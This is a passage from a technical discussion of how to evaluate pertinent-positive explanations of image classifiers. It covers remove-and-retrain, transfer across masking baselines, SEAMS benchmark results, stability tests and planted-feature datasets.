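The set {1} scores better on sufficiency because its drop is smaller, but {3} scores better on comprehensiveness because removing pixel 1 has no effect while pixel 2 can replace it.

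Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on what an explanation claims about the model. They break an evaluation down into the altered inputs it uses, how it scores the model's response to each, and how it combines the scores. A PP makes a claim about a single altered image, the kept set on its baseline. Validity tests exactly this claim, and CEM passes that test automatically. A useful test of a PP therefore has to go slightly beyond the claim, for instance by changing the background, the image or the network.

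### Retraining without the PP

The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) measures accuracy after retraining the network. To apply it to PPs, one would first delete the PP from every training and test image. A large fall in accuracy would show that the PPs contained information about the class that the rest of the image lacked.

A small fall in accuracy would not be evidence against the PPs. If most images contain a second sufficient set, as the toy image does, the new network can learn to use that one. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class, since it shows where the PP was. ROAR therefore mainly tests how much duplicate evidence a dataset contains. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their scheme because it changes the model instead of testing a fixed one.

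The reverse test, retraining on only the selected pixels, has a similar leak, as the CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% of each image showed.

### Moving a PP to another background

The most direct test beyond validity is to find a PP with one baseline and try it with others. In the toy case, {1} scores 0.6 on black, 0.1 on mid-grey and −0.4 on white, so it keeps class A on two of the three. The robust set {1, 4} keeps it on all three. This transfer rate, the share of baselines on which a PP keeps its class, would measure how much the PP depends on a particular background. Each extra background takes only one more run of the classifier.

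Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of explanation, which must keep the same class under every masking function in a chosen set. A masking function can replace the removed pixels with another photograph. In their experiments, however, ReX always set those pixels to zero.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, test transfer more thoroughly. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a compact mask that preserves a network's output. During the search, it fills the removed areas with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The team then kept the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest using ROAD, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds some noise. These are the average probabilities of the original class for two vision transformers:

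| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| DAVE, the best rival | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 45.1% |
| Extremal Perturbations | 23.7% | 26.2% |

SEAMS's masks still work well on a background that the search never used. Extremal Perturbations, the method of Fong and colleagues, also searches for masks that preserve the class, but it did worse here than most of the gradient-based methods. Optimising for sufficiency on one background evidently doesn't ensure sufficiency on another.

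Keeping a fixed 10% of the image also creates a problem for sparse masks. When Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS on ViT-B/16, the score fell from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. They explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. If a mask covers only 4% of the image, its ranking is little help in choosing the other 6% that the test keeps. This would also affect PPs, since the search makes them as sparse as it can. It would be fairer to test each PP at its own size and report that size next to the score.

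SEAMS also did well on the older tests. With a grey background and a smaller transformer, it scored 0.82 on insertion and 0.26 on deletion. A variant of deletion removes the least relevant pixels first, so higher scores are better. On this test, SEAMS scored 68.1 with ViT-B/16, compared with 61.9 for DAVE. The variant suits sufficient sets better than ordinary deletion does because it removes the pixels in the set last.

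Khadka and colleagues avoid circularity in another way when they evaluate DD-CAM. The search guarantees that a set of units inside the network is sufficient, but the test uses the pixels that the resulting heat map highlights, so DD-CAM could have failed it. On the vision transformers, confidence fell by an average of 8% with DD-CAM, compared with 14% for the best rival. On convolutional networks with a simple output layer, the gap was much narrower, with drops of 14% and 15%.

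None of these comparisons includes CEM, so how well its PPs would transfer is still unknown. The SEAMS team compared its method with nine others, Khadka and colleagues used only heat-map methods that draw on internal activations, and Kelly and Chockler used LIME and Grad-CAM.

### Small changes to the image

A stability test adds a little noise to an image or shifts it slightly, computes a new explanation and measures how much it overlaps with the old one. For a PP, low overlap may wrongly suggest that the classifier is unstable. Suppose pixel 1 of the toy image dims from 0.81 to 0.79. The full image's score barely changes, from 3.03 to 2.97. But the score for pixel 1 alone falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so {1} is no longer sufficient and the smallest PP grows from one pixel to two. A minimal set often scores only just above the decision threshold, so a tiny change to the image can make it insufficient.

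Comparing sets is even less reliable when an image has several sufficient sets, because two runs can return different sets that are both correct. A better test is to apply the old set to the new image and check whether the classifier still predicts the same class. If it does, the search has only switched to another valid set.

Trędowicz and colleagues measured a related kind of stability by running SEAMS five times on the same image with different random seeds. They compared masks by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. For masks that preserve the class probability, the average IoU between runs was 0.62 on the transformer ViT-S/16 and 0.60 on the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny. The average IoU between masks from the two different networks was only 0.13.

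The team concludes that the difference between architectures reflects the evidence each network uses, not noise in the search. The agreement between seeds supports this, but all five runs start from the same uniform mask and differ only in their random distortions, so they could all find one sufficient set and miss another. Starting from different masks would be a harder test. Varying the starting point would be essential for CEM, which always starts from a blank image, so repeated runs should agree anyway.

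### Planting the answer

All of these tests are limited because nobody knows the correct PP for a real photograph. Khadka and colleagues used radiologists' markings as a reference for 1,000 chest X-rays. DD-CAM's highlighted regions had an average IoU of 0.26 with the marked areas, compared with 0.18 for the best competing method. The highlighted regions covered 69% of the marked area, but only 31% of the highlighted area lay inside it.

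These figures are useful to a doctor who wants to find the disease. They are a valid test of faithfulness only if the network used the same part of the image as the radiologist. If it relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray instead, an accurate explanation would score zero.

A planted-feature dataset removes this uncertainty because only a known feature predicts the label. For example, one could give photographs random labels and add a small coloured symbol to each, using a different symbol for each class. If the trained network does well on new photographs with symbols and no better than chance without them, it must be using the symbols. One can then measure how often the PP includes the symbol and how many other pixels it keeps.

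Planted data would test PPs for a fault that validity cannot detect. The search might form a fake symbol from a patch of similar colour elsewhere in the photograph. The network would give this PP the right class, so it would count as valid, but on planted data the error would be obvious. The test would not apply to whichever class the network assigns to a blank image, since a PP for that class can be empty without anything being wrong.

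The CEM, CEM-MAF and PSEM papers tested their methods on ordinary datasets, where this check isn't possible. The toy classifier, whose subset-minimal PPs are {1} and {2, 3}, is a small planted-feature test. In the worked example of CEM's solver, the first image to reach class A kept pixels 1 and 2. It would count as a success on validity, but comparing it with the correct answer {1} shows that pixel 2 is unnecessary.
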